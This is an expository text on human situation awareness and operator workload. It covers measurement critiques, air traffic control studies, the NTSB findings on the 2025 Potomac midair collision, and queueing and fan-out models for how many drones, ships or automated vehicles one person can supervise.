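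However, a flow meter can show a correct reading that no one understands, so calling equipment "aware" risks hiding whether people understand the information, a step at which they often fail. Researchers also have few ways to measure a system's awareness. Most attempts map who or what holds each piece of information but don't produce a score for comparing designs. Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing whichever model fits the problem.

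Other critics doubt that situation awareness is a distinct thing. Sarter and Woods called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", such as attention and memory. Charles Billings made a related argument in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, a conference volume edited by Garland and Endsley (1995). He regarded situation awareness as an abstraction that nobody can measure, and warned against using it to explain errors. An investigator might say that a crew missed a warning because they had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence for the loss is that they missed the warning. This explanation is circular and can become a way of blaming the crew.

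In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness as a concept distinct from attention, memory, workload and performance. SAGAT also avoids the circularity, because the experimenter obtains the answers independently of any later error. Even Billings accepted that researchers could assess what an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation. The objection is therefore much stronger against citing "loss of situation awareness" as the cause of an accident than against testing people with specific questions.

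Billings himself put the concept to practical use. Following Richard Pew, he distinguished three levels of awareness: a perfect match with reality, the best awareness that the available information allows, and what the operator actually knows. If the plant had no meter on the flow to the process, even a perfect observer might be unable to tell the leak from a higher draw, and the plant would need another instrument. If the meter were there and operators still failed to identify the leak, they would need a clearer display or better training.

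Designers and testers still have not agreed on a definition of situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) calls for one, along with standard measures, and predicts that measurement will become harder as people work with more automation and AI.

### Designs that raise awareness scores

Suppose a new display raises operators' SAGAT scores by half a standard deviation. If awareness affects performance in proportion to the average correlation of 0.26, performance should improve by 0.13 standard deviations. Across the plausible range of correlations, the change would run from a loss of about 0.08 to a gain of 0.30. A higher awareness score is therefore weak evidence that the display will improve performance.

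A correlation between people also does not show how much performance would improve if a designer improved everyone's awareness. Experienced operators may have better awareness and also perform better for other reasons, such as faster and more accurate control movements. A display that gave novices the same awareness would not give them those skills. In that case, the average correlation would overstate the display's benefit.

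Random measurement error, by contrast, makes correlations look weaker than they are. If it made up half of the variation in awareness scores and 30 per cent of the variation in performance scores, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.26. SAGAT scores may well contain this much error. In one study of nursing students, SAGAT's internal consistency, which is 1 when all the questions rank people in the same way, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

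Automation can also hide the value of awareness. While the automatic controller is still keeping the tank full, the water level won't correlate with the operator's awareness. Studies that measure performance mainly while the automation is keeping the system under control may miss most of the benefit of a better display.

Failing to find a performance gain does not prove that there is none, either. An experiment needs about 63 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the half-standard-deviation rise in awareness. To have the same chance of detecting a performance gain of 0.13 standard deviations, it needs about 930 in each group, far more than researchers can recruit for most studies of trained operators. Researchers can make the test more informative by measuring awareness and performance during faults that the automation cannot handle, when differences in what operators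 know are most likely to affect the outcome.

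## How overload degrades situation awareness

A fault that the automation cannot handle usually gives the operator more to do and more to work out. Overload begins when this work needs more attention than the operator has, so something must go undone. The harm depends largely on what the operator neglects.

### What extra work does to each level

Perception suffers because the operator has less time to look. Suppose an operator has 30 readings to check, at two seconds each. With no other work, one round of checks takes a minute. If phone calls, procedures and control actions fill part of the operator's time, a round takes

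seconds per round = (30 × 2) ÷ (1 − share of time taken by other work)

The gap between readings is two minutes when other work takes 50 per cent of the operator's time, four minutes at 75 per cent, and ten minutes at 90 per cent. Going from 75 to 90 per cent therefore adds more delay than going from zero to 75. A ten-minute gap hardly matters for a slow leak in a tank, but a burst pipe could do a lot of damage in that time. In practice, an operator this busy will probably skip some readings.

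Understanding and projection suffer because the extra work also takes up working memory. A phone call between readings of the tank's two flow meters, for example, may make the operator forget the first value. Projection needs the most working memory, so overloaded operators would probably lose it first.

The evidence for that order is weak. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, tested all three levels in 30 young adults. Five insect-like figures moved around a grid and then vanished. Participants clicked where the figures had been (perception), identified which figures had been in two highlighted places (comprehension), and predicted which way one figure was heading (projection). Participants who later rated their workload above average had done worse at comprehension and projection, while the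 difference in perception narrowly missed statistical significance. Xiao and colleagues suggested that workload may harm the higher levels more.

Their own further analysis gives little support for this. When they used the full range of workload ratings instead of two groups, the correlations with poor performance were similar for perception (0.36), comprehension (0.46) and projection (0.42). The comprehension task was also closer to a memory test, since the figures had no meaning to work out. And because everyone did the same task, people may have rated it as hard because they kept losing track of the figures.

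The experiment also included eye tracking and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. People who rated their own awareness low made faster and more variable eye movements, but no eye measure distinguished the two workload groups. EEG activity in the theta band (4 to 8 Hz) at the front of the head was lower in people who reported a higher workload, although it usually rises as a task gets harder.

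Some overloaded operators may partly give up. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play Tetris at different difficulties while switching off occasional alarms. The researchers measured brain activation optically from blood oxygen and found that it rose with workload up to a point and then fell, possibly because of fatigue or disengagement. An operator with low brain activation could therefore have little to do or far too much.

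### What controllers let go

Professional operators do not seem to lose awareness level by level. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) showed 20 working controllers re-creations of 14 real incidents in which a controller had let aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Each re-creation stopped two minutes before the aircraft lost separation and again when they lost it. At each stop, the controllers completed a modified version of SAGAT, marking the aircraft on a blank map and answering questions about them. On average, they reported eight of about 13 aircraft.

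| What the controllers had to know | Average correct | Worse with more aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft were present | 67% | Yes |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 60% | Yes |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48% | Yes |
| Speed, within 10 knots | 28% | Yes |
| Which aircraft would soon leave the sector | 64% | Yes |
| Which pairs had lost or would lose separation | 86% | No |

The figures for altitude, heading and speed cover only the aircraft that a controller had reported, so in heavy traffic the controllers knew about a smaller share of the aircraft and knew less about those they reported. The last two questions both involve projection, but only one became harder with more traffic. The controllers apparently let less important information go so that they could keep track of what they needed to prevent collisions.

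This result probably overstates how well the controllers detected conflicts. Endsley and Rodgers did not count pairs that a controller wrongly named as being in conflict, so controllers were not penalized for naming many pairs. Every re-creation contained a conflict, which the controllers may have come to expect after the first. They were also watching someone else's traffic and did not have to give instructions.

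In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) had controllers handle simulated traffic themselves and telephoned them during the 30-minute scenarios with SPAM questions about the present and the future. Heavy traffic did not slow their answers to either kind of question. However, expert observers thought that the controllers planned less far ahead and prioritized less well when traffic was heavy. The controllers also made more altitude changes per aircraft, which Willems and Truitt took as another sign of poorer planning. Busy controllers could apparently still foresee where the traffic was going but had less time to arrange it well.

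### How experience helps, and what coping costs

Experience reduces the effort needed to interpret a situation. A controller who already knows the right action from a similar situation can skip planning and deciding, according to the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control.

Experts also need to remember less detail. Willems and Truitt describe research by Gronlund and colleagues in which controllers could not recall the exact altitudes of two aircraft but knew that one was higher, or at least that they were at different altitudes. This is enough to rule out a collision for the moment, and it takes up less memory than two numbers. In other work that Willems and Truitt cite, controllers remembered aircraft as being further along their paths than they were. If experts include movement in their mental picture as they form it, short-range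 projection may take little effort, which would help explain why they can still do it in heavy traffic.

These savings depend on the situation being familiar. A mental model supplies default values for whatever the operator has not checked, and under load the operator checks less and relies more on the defaults. An operator who knows that the process normally draws 50 litres a minute may stop reading that flow meter, and so may miss a change in the draw.

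Operators also cope by dropping tasks. Controllers in Willems and Truitt's busy scenarios marked their flight strips less, the paper slips on which they record each aircraft's progress. This frees time immediately, but without the notes controllers may have more to remember later. Cutting back on planning can be worse because it can add work. If poor planning means that an aircraft needs three altitude changes instead of two, the controller must give an extra instruction and check another reply, which leaves even less time to plan.

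Operators can also save effort by narrowing their attention to one problem, but this risks the attentional tunnelling that affected the crew of Eastern flight 401. Endsley and Rodgers summarise an analysis of errors that controllers and pilots had reported voluntarily. About half of the controllers' failures of perception were failures to monitor or observe available information. In the reports, 53 per cent of those failures were attributed to distraction by another task and 18 per cent to high workload. Voluntary reports are not a representative sample, and the two causes are hard to separate because a busy controller has more tasks to be distracted by.

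### Which tasks compete

Two tasks that take the same time can interfere with a third to very different degrees. Adams and Pew observed that an airline crew always has several tasks demanding attention, but the crew can talk while steering far more easily than they can read. Christopher Wickens explained such differences with multiple resource theory. He proposed that people have several pools of attention rather than one, and that tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools.

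The theory makes four distinctions. The first is between perceiving and thinking, which share resources, and responding, which uses others. The second is between spatial information, such as a position, and verbal information, such as a spoken instruction. The third is between seeing and hearing, and Wickens later extended it to touch. The fourth is within vision, between the detailed central vision used for reading and the peripheral vision that helps with steering and balance.

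| Two tasks at the same time | Expected competition |
|---|---|
| Reading a flow meter and reading a list of alarms | High, because both need central vision |
| Listening to a radio call and rehearsing a phone number | High, because both need verbal working memory |
| Watching aircraft on radar and listening to a weather report | Lower, because one is visual and spatial, the other heard and verbal |
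| Keeping a car in its lane and reading a road sign | Low, because steering relies largely on peripheral vision |
| Watching a trend and pressing a familiar button | Low, because one is perceiving and the other responding |

Wickens also turned the theory into a calculation. In a simple form, it is

interference = difficulty of task A + difficulty of task B + number of resources they share

Suppose an operator must watch two moving pointers, and each task has a difficulty of 2. Both tasks are perceptual, spatial and visual, and both need central vision, so they share four resources and score 8. If a voice reads out the second value instead, the tasks share only the perceptual stage and score 5. Because the units are arbitrary, the calculation can be used to rank designs but not to predict how many changes an operator will miss.

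The score does not fall to zero, because two hard tasks can overload a person even if they share very few resources. The theory also implies that a better choice of senses can improve awareness only so much, because perceiving and thinking share resources. An operator who takes in more readings, by eye or by ear, has less capacity left for working out what they mean. A spoken message can also interrupt whatever the operator was doing, whereas a visual one can be read later.

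Touch signals should help operators whose eyes are busy. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch signals improved performance most when workload was high. They tested whether a vibrating vest could improve situation awareness.

### Monitoring vehicles by sight and touch

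Eighteen postgraduate students and research staff, aged 24 to 35, monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten quiet seconds, a sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles or drones approached at 15 metres a second from about 50 metres away. Hazards could come from eight ground-level positions around the car or from 14 positions around the drone, at three heights.

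Participants used four camera views, the vest or both. The vest vibrated at a place on the back that corresponded to the direction of each hazard. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen added whether the hazard was above or below. When participants used only the vest, the screens were blank. After each trial they reported the number, positions and order of the hazards and then completed SART and the NASA-TLX. Each person did three trials in each of the six conditions. These are the average ratings:

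| Vehicle and display | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Total SART | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, cameras | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.99 | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car, vest | 3.46 | 4.56 | 5.27 | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car, both | 3.70 | 4.72 | 5.88 | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone, cameras | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 21.52 | 5.79 |

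The paper's text gives a SART score of 23.69 for the car with both displays, but its table gives 25.45. The table appears to be right. SART has three items each for demand and understanding and four for supply, so the components give 3 × 5.88 + 4 × 4.72 − 3 × 3.70, or about 25.4.

Monitoring the drone lowered the total SART score by an average of 3.8 points. Higher demand contributed −4.6 points and lower understanding −1.8, while higher supply added 2.6. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from participants rating the task as more demanding, because SART subtracts demand from the total by definition. The ratings do suggest some real loss, since understanding fell by 0.6 on a ten-point scale even though participants reported giving the task more attention.

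In all six conditions, people who rated demand higher also rated workload higher, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of a stable mechanism linking workload and awareness. A simpler explanation is that the two questionnaires overlap. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Braarud in which licensed control room operators' ratings of demand and supply grouped with their workload ratings, but their ratings of understanding did not. With 18 people, the correlations are also imprecise, and a result of 0.55 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

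The vest raised the total SART score whether or not participants could also see the cameras. Rated understanding was reliably higher only with both displays. Workload did not differ detectably between displays, but the experiment's statistical power to detect a difference as small as the one observed was only 0.39. Mean workload was slightly higher with both displays (5.30) than with cameras alone (5.09).

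The strongest reason for caution is that people who had only the vest and could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views. This may be because the vest signalled exactly where each hazard was. But people with blank screens also could not notice what the vest left out, and SART scores tend to be higher when people do not know what they have missed. Participants' spoken reports could have settled the question, but Wang and colleagues do not say how accurate those reports were.

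The vest-only condition does not test multiple resource theory either, because there was no visual task for the vest to compete with. Only the condition combining the vest and cameras tests it, and the result fits the theory but is weak support for it. The drone task also had both more hazard positions and a more complicated vibration code, so it is unclear which made it harder. At 15 metres a second, the hazards arrived in just over three seconds. A vest that helps for three seconds might become confusing or annoying over a shift, especially if it sometimes gave false alarms.

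### When workload and awareness come apart

Extra effort can preserve some situation awareness under heavy load. In Willems and Truitt's simulations, controllers who were directing heavy traffic reported more workload and took longer to pick up the telephone when called with questions, but they then answered as quickly as they did in light traffic. When asked afterwards to put the aircraft back in place on the display, however, they placed fewer correctly after heavy traffic than after light traffic.

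Low workload can also go with low awareness. In some scenarios, the same controllers monitored traffic without giving instructions. They reported less workload than when they directed the aircraft themselves, but in heavy traffic they took about twice as long to answer questions about the current situation. They did not notice the loss and rated their awareness about the same in both conditions.

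Endsley and Rodgers's results suggest that the amount of traffic predicts controllers' awareness better than their workload ratings do. The number of aircraft accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in the share of aircraft that controllers reported, while rated workload accounted for only 6 per cent. However, the workload ratings were partly guesswork, because the controllers were estimating how hard they would have found the traffic had they been controlling it.

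Counts of air traffic controllers' errors at each level of workload can understate the effect of overload, because they do not allow for how much time controllers spend at each level. Endsley and Rodgers cite several studies in which controllers made more errors at low and moderate workload than at high workload. If controllers spent 80 per cent of their time at low or moderate workload and made 60 of every 100 errors then, the other 40 errors would occur in 20 per cent of the time, and the error rate at high workload would be 2.7 times as high. The real proportions are unknown, and investigators estimated the workload after each error on a vague five-point scale. The National Academies concluded that managers of air traffic control need to consider the whole range of workload.

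### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists the tower team's loss of situation awareness among the causes and attributes it partly to high workload. One controller was handling both the airport's aeroplanes and the helicopters passing through, although the tower had enough people on duty to staff the two positions separately.

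NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) described the controller's workload to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, he was handling about ten aircraft and felt "a little overwhelmed". He considered asking for a second controller but decided against it when a helicopter left. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft. The last two minutes contained 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds, involving only six of the aircraft. He had to keep track of the other six without speaking to them.

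Two of the controller's omissions look like the effects of overload. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the airliner. He meant to tell the airliner's crew about the helicopter too, but other tasks intervened and he never did. About 20 seconds before the collision, an automatic alert warned that the two aircraft were in conflict. The rules called for him to give both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an action to take. Instead, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it. He had perceived the danger but had little time or capacity left to deal with it, and the NTSB noted that this response took less mental effort than composing a safety alert.

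The assistant controller, whose job included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the alert sounded. Multiple resource theory would predict a problem, because a person cannot read or write notes while searching the sky. The NTSB concluded that she should have put off the notes and watched the traffic.

The supervisor's awareness was poor for a different reason. He told investigators that the positions had not needed separating in the previous hour because there had been only one helicopter at a time, but there had been as many as five. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB attributed his lapse to reduced alertness and complacency. A workload rating from him might not have revealed the problem.

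Nobody measured the controller's awareness, so the NTSB inferred where his attention was from the aircraft he was talking to. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, since people can listen to one aircraft and look at another. It avoids the circularity that Billings warned about, because the traffic count, the radio recordings and the controller's own account are evidence of overload independent of the collision.

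It is harder to tell how much difference a lighter workload would have made. The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice said that he could see the airliner, and controllers at the airport routinely relied on such assurances, so a controller with time to spare might also have trusted him. The NTSB said only that with separate positions the helicopter "might have received" a better and earlier warning. Some of the tower's controllers preferred to combine the positions because they didn't have to coordinate with a second controller and felt more aware of the traffic.

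The helicopter crew's awareness also failed. The instructor was busy coaching the pilot and replied to the first warning almost at once, when several aircraft were visible only as points of light. He probably picked out the wrong one. Radio interference hid the word "circling", which would have hinted at the airliner's path, and a brief transmission from the helicopter later blocked the instruction to pass behind the airliner. The NTSB placed much of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration, for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and on an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

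## How many systems one operator can supervise

The number of systems one person can supervise depends on how often each system needs help, how long the help takes, and how long the system can safely wait for it. When several systems need help at once, the operator can attend to only one, and the others have to wait. The tower controller at Reagan National had this problem because he could speak to only one aircraft at a time.

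### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory treats the operator as a server, like a clerk at a counter. Utilisation is the fraction of the operator's time taken up by events that need handling:

utilisation = events per hour × hours per event

Forty events an hour at 60 seconds each take up 40 minutes of every hour, so utilisation is 67 per cent. The operator has 20 minutes to spare, but some events will still have to wait because they arrive while the operator is dealing with another.

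The simplest standard model, called M/M/1, assumes that events arrive at random and that one operator handles them one at a time. Handling times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The average wait before the operator starts on an event is then

mean wait = handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With an average handling time of 60 seconds, the model gives these results:

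| Events an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute | 4% |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes | 13% |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes | 36% |
| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes | 60% |

For an operator who can handle 60 events an hour, going from 40 to 50 an hour adds a quarter to the work but makes the wait two and a half times as long, because the operator can clear a backlog only in spare time. Suppose one difficult problem takes ten minutes. At 40 events an hour, about seven more arrive in the meantime, and the operator needs about 20 minutes to catch up. At 50 an hour, about eight arrive and catching up takes 50 minutes, during which another difficult problem may well come along.

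Waits are shorter when handling times vary less. If every event took exactly 60 seconds to handle, the waits would be half as long. In practice, waits are longer because events often come in bunches, for example when a storm or a closed road affects many vehicles at once.

### Is there a limit at 70 per cent?

A common rule is to keep utilisation below about 70 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, state that operators perform significantly worse beyond that level. They cite Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, Rouse's 1983 book of engineering models, and a study by Cummings and Guerlain that estimated how many vehicles an operator can control. A queueing analysis is weak evidence that people themselves perform worse above 70 per cent, since waits grow steeply in that range whether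 a person or a machine does the work.

The queueing formula has no threshold at 70 per cent either. The mean wait is 1.5 handling times at 60 per cent utilisation, 2.3 at 70 and 4 at 80. A better way to set a limit is to start from the longest acceptable mean wait and rearrange the formula:

highest utilisation = acceptable wait ÷ (acceptable wait + handling time)

If events take a minute to handle and can wait two minutes on average, the limit is 67 per cent, close to the usual rule. If they can wait only 30 seconds on average, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

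There is better evidence that high utilisation affects operators as well as queues. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that vehicles waited longer because of operators' inattention when utilisation was high. A computer simulation reproduced the experimental data more accurately when it included this relationship. One likely reason is that operators must also check systems with no pending events, and they can do this only when they are not handling events elsewhere. These results support keeping some operator time in reserve, but not a specific limit of 70 per cent utilisation.

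### Fan-out

Robotics researchers approached the problem from the vehicle's side. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can effectively control. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the operator takes to put it right:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others before the first needs help again, so fan-out is seven.

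This result holds only if no two drones ever need help at the same time, because seven drones at 30 seconds each take 210 seconds, a full cycle, and leave the operator no free time. If neglect and interaction times vary at random, as in the M/M/1 model, a standard queueing calculation gives a utilisation of 81 per cent with seven drones. Each drone waits an average of 48 seconds for attention and performs unacceptably about 30 per cent of the time. With four drones, utilisation is 53 per cent and the average wait is 16 seconds.

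Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time has two parts. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another, or wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise it needs help. If the two add up to 30 seconds, fan-out in the example falls from seven to four.

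The corrected formula double-counts some of the operator's work. It treats waiting time as operator time, but a vehicle waits in the queue because the operator is busy with another one, and that work is already included in interaction time. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, so a value measured with four may be wrong for seven. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control. Perkins (2025) argues more broadly in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that existing fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

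### Four drones and twelve operators

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times by having 12 people supervise four simulated military drones attacking air defences. Nine were officers or officer trainees, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones professionally. The drones flew themselves. The operators changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

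Three people used each of four versions of the software. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Waiting caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in the queue and 82 seconds for the interaction itself. Lost awareness caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Including the waits reduced the calculated fan-out in the busier session by 36 per cent with the automatic version of the software and by up to 67 per cent with the others.

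The version with suggestions did badly in the busier session. Its users spent their free moments trying to perfect the schedule and neglected existing problems. The tool was meant to prevent overload but gave them extra work, which a calculation based only on the number of replanning events would not have included.

The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because there were only three people per version. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from the time when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. Operators may have spent some of that time thinking about a problem they had noticed, and the measure excludes any time when they overlooked a drone while busy elsewhere. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the waits do not apply directly to real missions. Because everyone supervised four drones, the experiment could not test whether the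 corrected formula predicts how many drones are too many for one operator.

### The cost of switching

An operator who turns from one system to another has to work out where the new system is, what it is doing and what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell called this cognitive reorientation. Their software recorded when an operator selected a drone and when the operator sent it a command, but not when the operator had understood the situation, so Cummings and Mitchell could not separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz treated the time needed to acquire situation awareness as a separate quantity when assessing whether one person could control several semi-autonomous vehicles.

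Leaving out the time operators need to reorient themselves can cause large errors in estimates of how many systems they can supervise. Suppose a designer times operators who are already watching the right system and finds that events take 60 seconds. If operators in service need another 15 seconds to reorient themselves, utilisation at 40 events an hour is 83 per cent instead of 67, and the mean wait rises from 2 minutes to more than 6. In the drone example, 15 extra seconds of interaction reduce the fan-out from seven to five.

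The drop in performance when operators switch tasks also affects how managers should divide the work. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation MITRE, distinguishes two ways of allocating work in centres that support automated vehicles. Assignment-based allocation gives each operator a particular set of vehicles, while queue-based allocation sends the next request to whoever is free.

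A shared queue cuts waiting because no event waits for one operator while another is idle. Two operators who each receive 40 one-minute events an hour have a mean wait of 2 minutes if they work separately and 48 seconds if they share a queue. But an operator who has been following a vehicle may need less time to understand its problem. If sharing a queue adds 11 seconds of reorientation to every event, the mean wait is about as long as when the operators work separately.

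### Remote supervision of automated vehicles

The most direct recent test of how many vehicles a person can monitor is *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), an experiment by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell at Coventry University. Twenty-four people watched videos representing fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated cars, for 15 minutes each. They only had to spot cars that needed help and hand them over to an imaginary second operator. This separated monitoring the cars from solving their problems, whereas earlier studies had usually combined the two.

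Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. The study's abstract describes nine cars as manageable for short periods without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance dropped considerably. Both could be true if the drop was large but not statistically significant.

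Most of the demand on these operators must have come from watching the cars and judging whether ordinary stops were normal. The queue probably did not limit them. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports about one event designed to prompt an intervention per car every ten minutes, or 54 an hour for nine cars. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, so even if they spent all of that time on the car in question, these events would have filled only about 20 per cent of their time.

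Participants monitoring only three cars tended to hand over cars that did not need help. Across all fleet sizes, more than half of the unnecessary interventions occurred while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers, and participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. Each unnecessary handover gives the second operator another car to deal with, so assigning monitors very few vehicles could lengthen the queue for help.

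Some estimates of capacity are much higher because they cover a narrower task. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) calculated that one person might supervise 18 to 66 automated vehicles if that person only had to oversee every motorway merge. The paper based this estimate on how rarely vehicles merge and did not test how well people switch between vehicles.

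### What companies report

In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about the people who assist their automated vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives the clearest staffing figures: about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer if some vehicles are parked. Waymo's agents answer requests rather than monitor vehicles, so this ratio is not comparable with the five to seven cars in the Coventry experiment. An agent from a shared pool typically answers a request within seconds and then returns to the pool.

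It is hard to judge an operator's workload from the number of systems supervised without knowing how often those systems request help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. An older paper, *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), cites one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles for Cruise, a former robotaxi operator in San Francisco.

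Waymo's vehicles drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If they needed help as often as Cruise's did, each of the 70 agents would receive roughly 70 to 140 requests an hour. Assuming each request takes 20 seconds, agents would spend between 38 and 76 per cent of their time handling them. Waymo's true rate may be far lower, and the company told Markey that its vehicles resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers.

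Even if agents were busy 76 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of requests to a pool of 70 interchangeable agents would have to wait, compared with 76 per cent of requests to a single operator. For a large pool, the case for a limit near 70 per cent therefore depends more on how constant work affects people's attention than on the queue. However, Waymo's agents are not fully interchangeable, because they can handle only the types of request they are certified for.

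The companies also have ways to stop the queue from growing. According to the letters, Zoox tracks its assistants' utilisation in real time and can reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more assistants or move work to another centre. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull over safely if nobody responds. Assistants can work at a higher utilisation when vehicles can wait safely, although a stopped vehicle may still obstruct traffic.

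Remote assistants can respond quickly and still give poor help. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The cause of the assistant's mistake is unclear, but Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and pressure to answer quickly could discourage them from taking the extra seconds needed to understand a scene.

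The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Rudin and colleagues recommend ratios that change with conditions. Managers can calculate these ratios from workload measurements or work backwards from safety and performance across the whole operation.

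### Drones, ships and single pilots

ASSURE (2021), a drone safety research alliance, noted that US rules at the time prohibited one person from operating several commercial or public safety drones at once.

A European project called MUNIN proposed that one operator supervise six autonomous ships, actively monitoring each for five minutes and then passively watching all six for half an hour. Each ship would therefore get close attention for five minutes an hour. MUNIN did not explain in its report how it had arrived at this plan or whether anyone had tested it. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, had 13 men with maritime experience monitor one, three or six simulated vessels. Those with three or six rated their awareness lower and their workload higher than those with one. The groups were tiny and the control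 centre's interface was a first version, so the results justify testing the six-ship proposal but don't support a different number.

Airlines face the opposite change, from two supervisors per aircraft to one. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026) describes two proposals. In reduced-crew operations, one pilot would fly during quiet periods such as cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would supervise the automation from take-off to landing.

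If two pilots with separate duties are each busy with events 40 per cent of the time, giving all the work to one would keep that pilot busy 80 per cent of the time. In the M/M/1 queueing model, events would then wait six times as long, on average, before the pilot could attend to them. To prevent this, automation would have to remove a large part of the work, not just turn it into monitoring.

A lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check what they see. In the Boeing 737 simulator study, a second pilot cut the share of mode changes that nobody checked from 44 to 35 per cent, even if both pilots missed the same changes as often as possible. The review adds that lone pilots may not notice their own fatigue and recommends developing sensors to detect it.

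## What happens when alarms come too fast or too often

An operator who supervises many systems cannot keep checking them all, so designers use alarms to call attention to the one that needs it. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, describes an alarm as a signal, usually a sound with a flashing message, that a problem requires the operator to act. In terms of Wickens's SEEV model, an alarm adds salience to an important display that the operator has little reason to look at. If the leaking tank had an alarm that sounded when the valve reached 60 per cent, an operator who had not looked at the valve all shift would learn of the change forty hours before the level began to fall.

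Alarms direct the operator's attention well only when there are few of them. When many sound together, the operator again has to choose where to look, with less time and a lot of noise.

### How one fault sets off many alarms

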